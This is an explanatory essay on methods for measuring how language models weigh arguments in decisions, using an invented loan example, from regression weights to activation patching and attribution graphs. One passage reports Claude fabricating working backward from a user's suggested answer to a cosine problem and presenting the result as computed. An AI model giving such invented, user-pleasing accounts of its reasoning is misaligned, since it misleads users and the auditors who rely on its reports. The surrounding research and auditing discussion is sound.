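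An average can hide an effect completely. In Suttle and Lillis's order test, GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning chose the party named first in 51 per cent of trials, so on average it showed almost no preference for either position. Yet reversing the order changed the winner in 58 per cent of trials. Being named first seems to have helped in some cases and hurt in others, and these effects cancelled out in the average.

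An auditor can learn from published experiments which influences to look for, but not what happened in a particular application. To find that out, the auditor has to edit the prompt used for that firm and run it on the version of the model that made the decision, with the same instructions and settings. The auditor still needs to try several wordings and replacements of the contract argument, all of them about this firm. If the contract raises the log-odds by 1.4 on average over 100 applications but by only 0.1 in this one, the bank should not give the contract as the reason.

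## Measuring how much each consideration counts

Removing an argument from the prompt shows how much difference that argument makes when everything else stays the same. People usually mean more than this when they say that a model weighed the contract against the missed payments. They may mean that each argument counts for a definite amount and the model picks the side with the larger total. They may also mean that the model represents how strong each argument is and compares the two, which is a claim about its activations. An auditor can test the claim about amounts using only the model's outputs, because it has a simple mathematical form.

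### Fixed additions to the log-odds

In a logistic choice model, each consideration adds a fixed amount to the log-odds:

log-odds of "approve" = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here x₁ might be 1 if the prompt contains the contract argument and 0 if it doesn't, and w₁ is the weight of that argument. The constant b is the log-odds when every x is zero, so it includes the effects of the rest of the prompt and any general leaning from training. In this formula, an argument adds the same amount to the log-odds whichever other arguments are present.

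The auditor has to run four versions of the prompt to find out whether the loan decision fits this formula. The table gives two invented sets of results, which differ only for the version with neither argument.

| Arguments in the prompt | Log-odds if the effects add | Log-odds if they interact |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Contract only | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Missed payments only | −0.5 | −0.5 |
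| Both | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Suppose the log-odds are 2.0 when the prompt mentions only the contract, −0.5 when it mentions only the missed payments, and 1.0 when it mentions both. If they are 0.5 when it mentions neither, each argument has the same effect with or without the other, and the weights are +1.5 for the contract and −1.0 for the missed payments. If they are 0.0 with neither, the contract adds 2.0 on its own but only 1.5 alongside the missed payments. The difference of −0.5 is called an interaction, and it means the contract has no single weight. An auditor can't tell which case is true without running the prompt with neither argument.

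Whether effects add also depends on the scale. When the effects add in log-odds, the contract raises the probability of approval from 0.62 to 0.88 (26 percentage points) without the missed payments, and from 0.38 to 0.73 (35 points) with them. The same results would therefore look like an interaction to someone who measured probabilities.

An interaction between arguments can be reasonable. A firm that misses payments may also fail to deliver on its supply contract, so a sensible loan officer could give that contract less weight. We would still say the officer weighed both arguments. Fixed weights are the simplest exact meaning of "weighing", but a decision can depend on the content of both arguments without fixed weights.

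Someone who still wants one number per argument can use the Shapley value from game theory, which averages an argument's effect over every order of adding the arguments. With the interaction, this gives the contract 1.75 and the missed payments −0.75, which sum to the total change of 1.0. But the contract doesn't add 1.75 in any of the four prompts, so a bank that used this figure in a letter would have to explain that it is an average.

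Interactions are also harder to measure than single effects, because each is calculated from four results and their errors accumulate. If the choice of wording gives each result a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimated interaction has a standard deviation of 0.2, so an interaction of −0.5 could come out as −0.2. Averaging ten independent wordings of each version would reduce the interaction's standard deviation to about 0.06.

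### Estimating weights from many cases

Ten considerations that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Researchers instead vary many considerations at once, record the model's choices, and use logistic regression to find the weights that make those choices most probable. This works only if the considerations vary independently. If every test firm with a contract also had a guarantee from a parent company, researchers could not use regression to determine which of the two affected the model's choices.

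*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) describes a typical design. The model chooses between options A and B, each rated low, medium or high on the same four attributes. The researchers code these levels as −1, 0 and 1, have the model make each choice three times, and fit a weight to the difference between A and B on each attribute. They then calculate how much each attribute contributed to a particular choice, counting the contribution as positive if it favoured A.

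A consideration's weight is different from its contribution to a particular decision. Suppose the loan model subtracts 0.5 from the log-odds for every missed payment. The weight is the same for all firms, but the contribution is −1.0 for a firm that missed two payments and zero for a firm that missed none. A bank needs the contribution to explain its decision in a letter to one firm, while a regulator needs the weight to see how the model treats missed payments in general.

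*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) used the same method to compare models with 25 physicians. It asked each model about each clinical case ten times, fitted a weight for each of four values that could favour one action over another, and fitted the same formula to the physicians' choices. It left out the constant b because the order of the two actions was randomised, so neither position should have had an advantage. A bank couldn't leave out b, because "approve" and "refuse" are not interchangeable and a model may favour one of them before it reads any arguments.

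If a bank asked a model to pick one of several firms, the analysis would need the version for more than two options. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) applies this version to models' choices between immigrants' profiles. Each profile gets a score, the weighted sum of its attributes, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as it does with a model's logits. This resemblance doesn't mean that the model computes such a weighted sum to get its logits.

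When the interface gives the model's probabilities, the regression should use them instead of the chosen words. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) points out that choosing A with a probability of 98 per cent reveals more about a model's preferences than choosing it with a probability of 52 per cent, although both count as a choice of A. The experimenters therefore enter each trial into the regression twice, once as a choice of A and once as a choice of B, and weight each entry by the model's probability of making that choice.

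They also divide the difference on each attribute by that attribute's range, which puts attributes such as income and missed payments on a common scale. The resulting weights depend on the range. If the test firms missed between zero and two payments, the loan model's weight for missed payments would be −1.0, but if they missed between zero and twelve, it would be −6.0, even though each missed payment has the same effect in both cases. A claim that missed payments count more than income in the model's decisions is therefore incomplete without the ranges.

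Finally, they rescale the weights so that the largest is 100. This is useful for comparing a model's relative priorities with its target priorities, but it removes information about how strongly the model responds overall. Weights of 3.0 and 1.5 become 100 and 50, and so do weights of 0.3 and 0.15, even though a model with the smaller weights would barely react to either consideration.

A regression without interaction terms returns one weight per consideration even when no such weights exist. Suppose the model approves only firms with both a contract and a guarantee, with log-odds of 1.0 for those firms and −0.5 for all others. The additive formula that fits best by least squares gives each consideration a weight of 0.75 and predicts log-odds of 0.63 for firms with both, −0.13 for firms with one and −0.88 for firms with neither. These predictions all have the correct sign, so the formula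 gets every majority decision right. But it wrongly implies that having only one of the two raises a firm's log-odds. To detect this error, the auditor has to compare the predicted log-odds with the measured ones, or add interaction terms and see whether the fit on new cases improves.

Fitted weights can nevertheless be stable enough to be useful. *JudgeProfile* (2026) studied language models that judge which of two texts is better. The researchers fitted weights separately to two halves of each judge's data, and the corrected correlation between the two sets of weights was at least 0.91 for every judge. Between different judges, it averaged only 0.61. So the weights seem to describe something lasting about each model. The researchers add that the weights describe a judge's behaviour, "not its internal computation".

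### Attention weights

Attention weights are part of the internal computation, but they don't measure how much an argument counts for or against a decision.

One reason is that they are never negative, so they can't show whether the missed payments pushed the model towards refusal or approval. They also always sum to one, so adding a sentence about the weather would take some share from the contract and the missed payments, even if the decision stayed the same.

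The effect also depends on the value that attention carries from each position. Suppose one attention operation at the last position gives a share of 0.88 to a token in the contract argument and 0.12 to a token in the missed-payments argument. At a full share, the value from the contract would raise the log-odds by 0.1, and the value from the missed payments would lower them by 2.0. Multiplying by the shares gives +0.09 and −0.24, so the missed payments have the larger effect despite getting much less attention. In a real model, later layers could strengthen, cancel or reverse either effect.

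A model with several dozen layers has hundreds or more of these operations, each with its own shares. By the later layers, the activation at "secure" may also contain information from earlier sentences, so a large share for that position may not be a large share for the contract argument. A chart that highlights the words with the most attention may help an auditor choose what to test, but it doesn't provide the weights in the formula above.

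### Models trained to use known weights

If researchers don't know how much weight a model gives each consideration, they can't easily tell whether a method for finding those weights works. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) addressed this by training known weights into OpenAI's 2024 models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to see whether the models could then state them.

They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice. Macbeth always chose between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options in every choice differed on five numerical attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each decision-maker, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100. The preferred option was the one with the higher score:

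score = ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + … + ω₅o₅

where ω is the weight of an attribute and o is the option's value on it, scaled to a common range. Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to want a small flat with low ceilings as a large one with high ceilings.

The researchers then fine-tuned both models, or trained them further, on 50 choices by each decision-maker. These 5,000 examples contained the options and the choices but not the weights. The researchers then had the models make 50 new choices for each decision-maker, each in a separate context, and used logistic regression to estimate the weights the models were using. The estimated weights correlated with the random target weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had mostly learned the preferences.

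Next, the researchers showed the models further pairs of options and asked them to report how heavily they were weighting each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100. The models didn't give a decision and couldn't see their earlier ones, so they couldn't work out their weights from choices in the context. The researchers averaged ten reports for each decision-maker. The reported weights correlated with the weights in use at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, which makes it unlikely that the fine-tuned models were just guessing what most people want from a flat.

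A correlation of 0.54 is far above chance, but the reports account for only about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights. If we treat both sets of weights as normally distributed around zero, a report with this accuracy would have the wrong sign about a third of the time, describing a consideration that counted against an option as one that counted in its favour, or the reverse. Some of the inaccuracy may come from the regression, which estimated five weights from only 50 choices.

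Plunkett and colleagues then improved the models' reports by training them on correct reports for half of the decision-makers and testing them on the other half, then swapping the halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training used the original random weights as the correct answers, rather than the slightly different weights that the models had ended up using. This kept the models from succeeding by learning to report how they had deviated from the targets, probably toward common sense. The researchers cite 0.80 as the highest correlation anyone has found between people's reported and actual weights.

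The researchers also tested the models on 100 new decision-makers, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals, for whom they had trained no preferences. The models' choices therefore depended on what they had already learned about such a person. Training on reports about the original 100 decision-makers also raised the correlation for these new ones, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

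This result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the one with random weights. A model that chooses cereals by common sense can also use common sense to guess its weights, without any access to how it chose. The training may have taught the models to express such guesses better on the scale from −100 to 100. Plunkett and colleagues suggest that learning to choose in a certain way may also have taught the models to describe that way of choosing. They don't claim that the models introspect, even when the weights are random.

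These findings are harder to apply to an ordinary loan decision. The fine-tuned models learned from choices that followed an additive rule exactly, so a regression without interactions was the right way to recover their weights. Nobody trained the loan model on such a rule. The same regression would still produce a weight for the contract, and the model would still report one if asked, but the two weights could agree even if the contract's actual effect depended on the missed payments. The experiments also used five numbers in a fixed list, whereas a loan application contains sentences that the model has to interpret before it can weigh them.

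### Evidence that accumulates in the context

How much a consideration counts can also change with the amount of evidence already in the prompt. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) studied this by putting up to 128 examples in the prompt. Each example asked whether the model would make a given statement, and gave the answer that fitted a particular persona, such as a psychopathic one. The researchers then asked a new question of the same kind and measured the probability of the answer that fitted the persona.

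They started from Bayes' rule, by which the log-odds of a hypothesis equal its log-odds before the evidence plus the log of how much better it explains the evidence than the alternative does. If every example counted equally, N examples would add an amount proportional to N. Earlier research had found that a model's surprise at each new example falls as a power of the number it has already seen. Adding up terms that shrink as 1/n^α gives a total proportional to N^(1−α), so the effect of examples grows more slowly than their number. The full formula is

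log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The constant b is the model's initial leaning, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α is the discount. The term a·m is the effect of steering, in which researchers add a chosen vector to the model's activations. Here m is the size of the addition, and a is its effect per unit.

Suppose b is −4, γ is 1, α is 0.5 and there is no steering. The log-odds of the persona's answer are then −4 without examples, −2 with 4 examples, 0 with 16 and 4 with 64. The first example adds 1.0, but the sixteenth adds only about 0.13. The corresponding probabilities are 0.02, 0.12, 0.50 and 0.98, which is why a model's behaviour can seem to change suddenly although the log-odds rise smoothly.

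Steering shifts this curve without changing its shape on the log-odds scale. Adding 1.0 to the log-odds moves the even split from 16 examples to 9, and subtracting 1.0 moves it to 25. Bigelow and colleagues interpret this as a change in the model's initial leaning, because steering adds the same amount whatever evidence the context contains. If steering had made the model respond more strongly to each example, the curve would have become steeper.

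The formula predicted the results well. At steering strengths not used to fit it, its predictions correlated with Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities at 0.98, averaged over five personas. Any S-shaped curve that rose in roughly the right place would also correlate highly, so a stronger test is how well the formula predicted the number of examples the model needed to reach an even split. That correlation was 0.97 for Llama and 0.91 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The formula fails with very strong steering, which drives the answers towards 50 per cent, and in some models steering had no clear effect.

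These results support log-odds as a good scale for adding influences on a model. However, the evidence consisted of repeated examples with answers, not arguments, and all of it favoured the same persona. The researchers also fitted the curve to averages over 100 random sequences of examples, so a single sequence might not follow it. If arguments behave the same way, the fifth reason to approve a loan will count for less than the first. This would be reasonable if the fifth repeated what the others already established, but not if it were independent evidence that the borrower would repay.

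*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which, unlike in the persona experiments, there is a correct amount for each observation to count. One of four buttons lights up red with a probability of 0.9 and green otherwise, while the other three are equally likely to show either colour. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to name the unusual button. The log-odds that a button is the unusual one, compared with any particular other button, should rise by ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, each time it shows red and fall by 1.61 each time it shows green.

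The researchers fitted a formula in which evidence could count for more or less depending on when it arrived. Its parameter β is positive if later results count more, negative if earlier results count more, and zero if all results count equally, which is correct in this game. With a β of 0.5, for instance, the result from two presses before the last counts 37 per cent as much as the last one. A separate parameter measures how decisively the final choice follows from the weighted total. The best players, human or model, had a β close to zero. In the eight models tested with both less and more reasoning before the answer, more reasoning usually brought β closer to zero and made the choice more decisive.

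In one game, the evidence favoured button C until about the eleventh press and then button A. The formula fitted to OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b also switched to A when the model reasoned more, but stayed at C when it reasoned less. In the loan example, moving the contract argument after the missed payments lowered the log-odds from 1.0 to 0.8. That difference might shrink if the bank lets the model reason before answering, but the auditor would have to measure the weights again, because those from immediate answers may no longer apply.

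### Combining scored arguments by an explicit rule

A bank could combine the arguments outside the model instead of estimating how the model combines them. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for deciding whether claims are true. A language model writes one argument for the claim and one against it, and can also write arguments for and against each of those. The model then scores each argument's strength from 0 to 1. A fixed rule called DF-QuAD calculates the claim's final strength from these scores, and the system accepts the claim if the result is above 0.5.

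The rule combines the supporting arguments into a single number s, and the attacking arguments into a single number a, by the formula 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…, where the v's are the strengths of the arguments. One argument keeps its own strength. The claim also has a base score, which is its strength before any arguments. The rule then gives:

- if s is larger than a, base + (1 − base)(s − a);
- if a is larger than s, base − base(a − s);
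- if they are equal, the base score.

Suppose the claim that the bank should approve the loan has a base score of 0.5. The contract supports the claim with a strength of 0.8, and the missed payments attack it with a strength of 0.6. The result is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6, so the system approves the loan.

An explicit rule doesn't give each argument a fixed weight either. If a guarantee with a strength of 0.5 also supports the loan, the combined support is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and the result rises from 0.60 to 0.65. Without the contract, the same guarantee would raise the result from 0.20 to 0.45. On the log-odds scale, the guarantee adds about 0.2 with the contract and 1.2 without it. Unlike with the loan model, anyone can calculate this interaction from the rule without running experiments.

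People can also dispute a particular step. In one example from Freedman and colleagues, the system wrongly rejected a claim because of an attacking argument with a score of 0.9. A user who noticed that the argument was fallacious could lower its score to 0.5, and the system would then accept the claim. Freedman and colleagues proved that raising the score of an argument on one side can never move the result towards the other side. There is no such guarantee for an instruction in an ordinary prompt, such as "give less importance to the missed payments".

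The system was about as accurate as asking the same model directly, but its accuracy depended on where the base score came from. With GPT-4o mini on claims from medical exams, the system was right 71 per cent of the time when the model supplied a base score for the claim, and 62 per cent when the researchers fixed the base score at 0.5 so that only the two arguments counted. Asking the model how confident it was in the claim, with no arguments, also gave 71 per cent. The generated arguments therefore did not make the model's own opinion more accurate on these questions. An explanation that listed only the two arguments would leave out the base score, which was probably the most important part.

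In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni extended the approach to recommending treatments for glioblastoma, a brain tumour. Their system, ArgEval, takes general arguments for and against each treatment from clinical guidelines and scores them once, before it processes any patient's case. Each argument has conditions, and the system drops the argument if the patient doesn't meet them. For an 85-year-old man whose tumour was in the thalamus, where surgeons couldn't safely remove it, the system dropped both arguments for surgery. Two arguments against it remained, with scores of 0.88 and 0.7. Their combined attack is 1 − 0.12 × 0.3 = 0.964, which lowers surgery's score from its base of 0.5 to about 0.02.

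Because patients share the same general arguments, a correction for one patient also changes the advice for others. After looking at this patient's recommendations, the researchers adjusted several scores for one type of radiotherapy and clarified two definitions that affected the advice on surgery. Agreement with an oncologist-reviewed standard rose from 80 to 88 per cent across all 360 test patients. A bad correction would also affect other patients' advice. Before any corrections, agreement ranged from 44 to 88 per cent, depending on the model and on settings such as whether each treatment had its own base score.

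In both systems the scores come from a language model, so the rule explains how 0.8 and 0.6 led to approval but not why the contract received 0.8. The auditor can test that score in the same way as a decision, by paraphrasing the sentence about the contract, replacing it, or changing the contract's length. If the score stayed at 0.8 for a lapsed contract, the approval would not depend on whether the firm had a valid contract, even though the auditor could inspect every step from the scores to the approval.

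## Finding the argument in the model's activations

An auditor can run all of the tests above without looking inside the model. They show whether the log-odds of approval change with the contract's content and strength, but they can't show whether anything in the model represents the point that the firm's income is secure. Finding that out requires the activations, which companies that sell access to their models usually don't provide.

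Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, argues that researchers need to look inside AI systems because intelligent-looking behaviour can be mimicry, and how a system carries out a task matters to whether it understands. One of his examples is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but was responding to unintended cues from people nearby. The example only partly supports his case, because investigators discovered this from behaviour, by varying the conditions and noticing that Hans's performance depended on whether the questioner knew the answer. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think it is misleading to treat the study of mechanisms and the study of behaviour as opposed, since behaviour indicates what needs explaining and which mechanisms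 are plausible. If the loan model responds to dependable income in many wordings, the auditor already has a good idea of what to look for in its activations.

### What a probe can show

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a model's activations. For the loan model, the auditor could write several hundred applications, half of them from firms with secure income, and record the activation h at the end of each one in a chosen layer. Training finds a vector w and a constant c for which

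w·h + c

is positive for firms with secure income and negative for the others. If the probe also classifies new applications correctly, the activations contain information about whether a firm's income is secure.

The probe might only have learned to detect the word "secure", so the new applications should include some that describe a dependable income in other words and some that use "secure" about something else, such as a car park. With a more complex classifier, there is another problem. The activations still carry much of the application's wording, so the classifier could infer from it that the income is secure even if the model never did. To check for this, researchers can train the same kind of classifier on arbitrary labels. If it learns those equally well, its success with secure income is little evidence about the model.

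Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the wide range of information that researchers found in activations between 2016 and 2019, and warns that the field still has to consider carefully what follows from such findings.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a representation that a model used for one task and not for another. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish. They could read "Spanish" from its activations both when it had to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language and when it only had to continue the passage. Replacing the "Spanish" vector with the "French" one changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still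 continued the passage in fluent Spanish, presumably because it also represented the language in some other form. Reading the activations alone would have given no reason to expect this difference between the tasks.

### Patching the loan decision

Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information in its activations. The auditor runs the model on two prompts, copies some activations from the first run into the second, and lets the second run finish.

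In the invented loan results, the log-odds are 1.0 with the supply contract ("so its income is secure") and −0.4 with the copier contract ("so its printing is secure"). Both sentences end in the same word. Suppose the auditor copies the activations at "secure" in a band of middle layers from the supply run into the copier run, and the log-odds rise from −0.4 to 0.65. The share of the difference that these activations carry is

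(0.65 − (−0.4)) / (1.0 − (−0.4)) = 1.05 / 1.4 = 0.75

The activations at this word in these layers are therefore enough to produce 75 per cent of the difference between the two prompts. The embedding of "secure" is the same in both runs, so the effect must come from information that attention moved there from earlier words. A model that reacted only to the word "secure" would not show this effect.

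The 75 per cent is a share of the 1.4 difference between two prompts, not of the decision. The missed payments, the instructions and the model's general leaning are the same in both runs, so the patch doesn't measure their effects. A letter stating that the contract was 75 per cent of the reason for the loan would be wrong.

The result also doesn't show what the activations represent. The two sentences differ in topic as well as in what they imply about repayment, and the patch copies every difference that has reached the word "secure". The auditor can also copy activations from other prompts, each time from the last word of the sentence. If "a hospital will buy from it until 2029, so its earnings are dependable" has nearly the same effect, the activations probably carry something that doesn't depend on the wording. The sentence that mentions the firm's income without indicating whether it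 will last should have little effect, and a sentence about a cancelled contract should lower the log-odds.

Two places can carry the same information, so it also doesn't follow that the other 25 per cent must be somewhere else. Suppose the auditor does the reverse and copies the activations at "secure" from the copier run into the supply run, and the log-odds fall only from 1.0 to 0.8, which is 14 per cent of the difference between the runs. The activations at "secure" were enough to produce most of the effect, but replacing them removed little of it, perhaps because the activations at the full stop after the word carried the same information.

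Some patches would give 100 per cent without being informative. Copying the embeddings at every position amounts to changing the prompt, and copying the last layer's activation at the last position copies the answer, since the model computes its logits from that vector alone. A patch is informative only if it copies a limited part of the computation between those two points.

In steering, the auditor adds a vector to the model's activations instead of copying activations from another run. The vector might be the average activation for firms with secure income minus the average for other firms. Averaging over many applications makes the vector less dependent on one pair of sentences. But adding it can produce activations that no real application would produce, and the vector may raise the probability of "approve" directly. Successful steering therefore shows that the model can respond to the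 vector, but is weaker evidence that the model used the same direction when it decided on this firm. Removing that direction from the activations in the original run is a closer test of this. If the model approved because it represented the income as secure, the log-odds of "approve" should fall.

### Causal abstraction

A patch shows that something at one place in the model affects its answer. Saying that the model approved because the contract makes the income secure also implies that the model went through a particular step. Researchers can test this with causal abstraction. They write the proposed steps as a small algorithm and match each of its variables to a part of the model's activations. They then check whether changing that part affects the model's answer in the same way that changing the variable affects the algorithm's answer.

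Suppose we hypothesize that the loan model refuses a firm only if the firm has missed payments and its income is not secure. This algorithm has two inner variables, S for secure income and M for missed payments.

| Secure income (S) | Missed payments (M) | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | approve |

The auditor first picks the part of the activations that supposedly carries S. Copying this part from a firm with secure income into the firm that the model refuses should change the answer to "approve", but the answer would also change if the part carried the finished verdict. A better test is to copy the same part from the refused firm into a firm with secure income and no missed payments. The algorithm then has S = 0 and M = 0, so it still approves. If the model switches to "refuse", the part carried the verdict rather than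 a fact about income.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, set out the formal definition. For this example it requires that, for any two applications x and x′,

model's answer to x, with the S-part copied from x′ = algorithm's answer to x, with S copied from x′

The same must hold for M, and for changing both at once. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the model and the algorithm agree. A high score can be misleading. Suppose the four kinds of firm are equally common and the auditor pairs them at random. Copying S then changes the algorithm's answer only when x has missed payments and the two firms differ in S, which is a quarter of the time. A part of the activations that had no effect would therefore score 75 per cent.

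The part that carries S is often a combination of the numbers in the vector rather than a particular set of them. To find it, researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function that describes the same activation in new coordinates. Suppose an activation has two numbers, a and b, and their sum carries S. The map replaces them with u = a + b and v = a − b. If the first run gives (5, 1) and the second gives (2, 0), then u is 6 in the first and 2 in the second. Copying only u into the second run gives u = 6 and v = 2, which converts back to the activation (4, 2). The model then continues from that activation. This map is linear, as are nearly all the maps researchers use in practice.

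### Steps that the text leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues used a related approach to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at "Austin" as the capital of the state containing Dallas. A model's neurons typically respond to many unrelated things, so they trained a replacement for the feed-forward layers with 30 million features, which are active less often and easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph showing which features promoted which others and, eventually, the answer. The graph included error nodes for whatever the replacement failed to reproduce.

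A graph of this kind describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph's predictions on Claude. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the features for Texas became weaker, but those that promote naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, taken from a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". An algorithm that first finds the state and then its capital would behave this way.

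The model also had a shortcut alongside the two steps. The loan model could similarly have one route from the contract through secure income to "approve", and another that goes from "signed contract" to "approve" without assessing the income. Finding the first route wouldn't rule out the second, so the auditor would still need to test the model on worthless contracts.

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose to publish successful cases, and even in those the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The experiments show that a model can take an unstated step, but not how often models do.

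In another example, the step depended on the conclusion. Claude had to work out the cosine of 23423, which it can't do directly, and multiply it by 5. The user said they had got 4 by hand. The graph showed Claude dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or dividing by 5 moved its answer away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested result, Claude changed its working to reach the new one. But when it had to find the square root of 64, it got 8 whatever the user suggested. So an auditor who finds a representation of secure income in the loan model should check that it comes from the contract. If the prompt hinted that the bank wanted to approve the loan, the model might represent the income as secure because of the hint.

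Gurnee and colleagues tested unstated steps on larger sets of prompts with a method they call the Jacobian lens. It gives each word in the vocabulary a vector in each layer. To compute these vectors, they measured how a small change to an activation in that layer changes the final activations at the same and later positions, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts. The average is a matrix J, and the vector for a word is

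vector for the word = (the word's row in the model's last matrix) × J

Averaging matters because a single prompt would mix the model's general readiness to say a word with the activation's effects in that particular context. The "J-space" consists of combinations of a few of these vectors, usually at most 25, and accounts for no more than about 10 per cent of the variation in activations.

One of their prompts asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appears in the lens, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" vectors in the activations and left everything else unchanged. Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that required an unstated step, swaps like this produced the answer that fitted the new step 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent of the time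 in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The "spider" vector might work only because it contains some of the answer "8". To check this, the researchers also exchanged the vectors for the answers. Exchanging the unstated steps took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network, which suggests that the model uses the unstated step before it has computed the answer.

The J-space also seems to affect the model's answers more than its share of the variation suggests. For 90 prompts, Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for the unstated steps without using the lens, and divided each into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space parts changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of cases, though they held only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation. Swapping the remainders did so in 28 per cent of cases, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers kept the J-space from changing in response.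 An auditor who looks for the largest difference between two activations could therefore miss the part that most affects the answer.

Their experiment closest to the loan example had the model choose between A and B. The prompt described a series of earlier choices ending with A, and whether the latest outcome had made the model happy or sad. The lens showed words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one, and swapping them reversed the choice in both directions. This is good evidence that the model's strategy affected its choice. But a strategy is close to a decision, so the experiment doesn't isolate the reason for it, which was the outcome.

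The lens can also miss reasons. It finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and "dependable income" is two words. Many tasks hardly depend on the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens vectors at each position, the model could barely answer the questions with unstated steps, but its scores on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification stayed about the same. A one-word loan decision could resemble either kind of task, so the contract may have affected the decision even if the auditor doesn't find "secure" in the lens.

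### Whether models represent support

"Spider" and "Texas" are facts that a model fills in. The contract is a reason only if the model also represents that one statement supports another. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) studied the strictest kind of support, in which the premises guarantee the conclusion.

Researchers gave ten models 1,280 syllogisms, covering all 64 types, and asked whether each was valid. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid by the traditional rules, though its conclusion is false. "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; so some dogs are canines" is invalid, though its conclusion is true. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B correctly judged every valid syllogism with a true conclusion, but only 61 per cent of the valid ones with a false conclusion. It correctly judged 98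 per cent of the invalid syllogisms with a false conclusion and 68 per cent of those with a true one.

Bertolazzi and colleagues measure this bias as the average of the two gaps in accuracy, which here is (0.39 + 0.31)/2 = 0.35. A model whose judgements of validity depended only on whether the conclusion was true would score 1. Qwen's score fell to 0.10 when it wrote out its reasoning first. The loan model answers in one word, the condition in which this bias was larger.

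To see where the bias comes from, the researchers computed a validity vector by taking the average activation just before the model answered "valid" and subtracting the average just before it answered "invalid". They built a plausibility vector in the same way from a separate task, in which the model judged whether conclusions were true. Adding or subtracting the validity vector reversed nearly all of the model's judgements of validity in late layers but had almost no effect in early layers. The two vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity between 0.53 and 0.64 (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). Adding the plausibility vector could reverse judgements of validity, and adding the validity vector could reverse judgements of plausibility. Models in which the two vectors were more alike showed more bias.

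It is less certain that the validity vector represents support. The researchers sorted the activations by the answer the model was about to give, and the vector works only in late layers, so it may partly represent the answer "valid". They compared it with vectors from two other yes-or-no tasks, judging whether a request was harmless and whether one category contained another. The similarities were between −0.17 and 0.13, so a general tendency to answer positively can't explain the overlap between the validity and truth vectors. But "valid" is closer in meaning to "true" than to "harmless", and answers with similar meanings might have similar vectors whether or not the model assesses support.

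This is a reason for caution about any vector that an auditor labels "supports approval". The vector might also respond to firms that the model would have expected to get a loan anyway. Pairing bad arguments with strong applicants, and good arguments with weak ones, would help separate the vector's response to the argument from its response to the applicant.

### When the choice becomes fixed

A representation can't have helped produce an answer if it appeared only after the model had settled on one. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tried to find the layer at which a model settles on its answer. They gave four models with 2 to 8 billion weights 100 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests. They then used the logit lens, which applies a model's final matrix to the activations of earlier layers, to see how each layer ranked the answer letters.

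The rankings changed abruptly at one layer. When a Qwen model answered common-sense questions, layer 24 ranked the correct letter first 26 per cent of the time, about what chance would give with four options. Layer 25 did so 87 per cent of the time, and the final layer 86 per cent. The change was less complete in Llama 3.1 8B, where the figure for the same test rose from 24 to 63 per cent at layer 18 of 32 and reached 80 per cent by the final layer, so the later layers still changed many answers. Further training improved both models' answers, but the abrupt change still occurred at the same layer in each.

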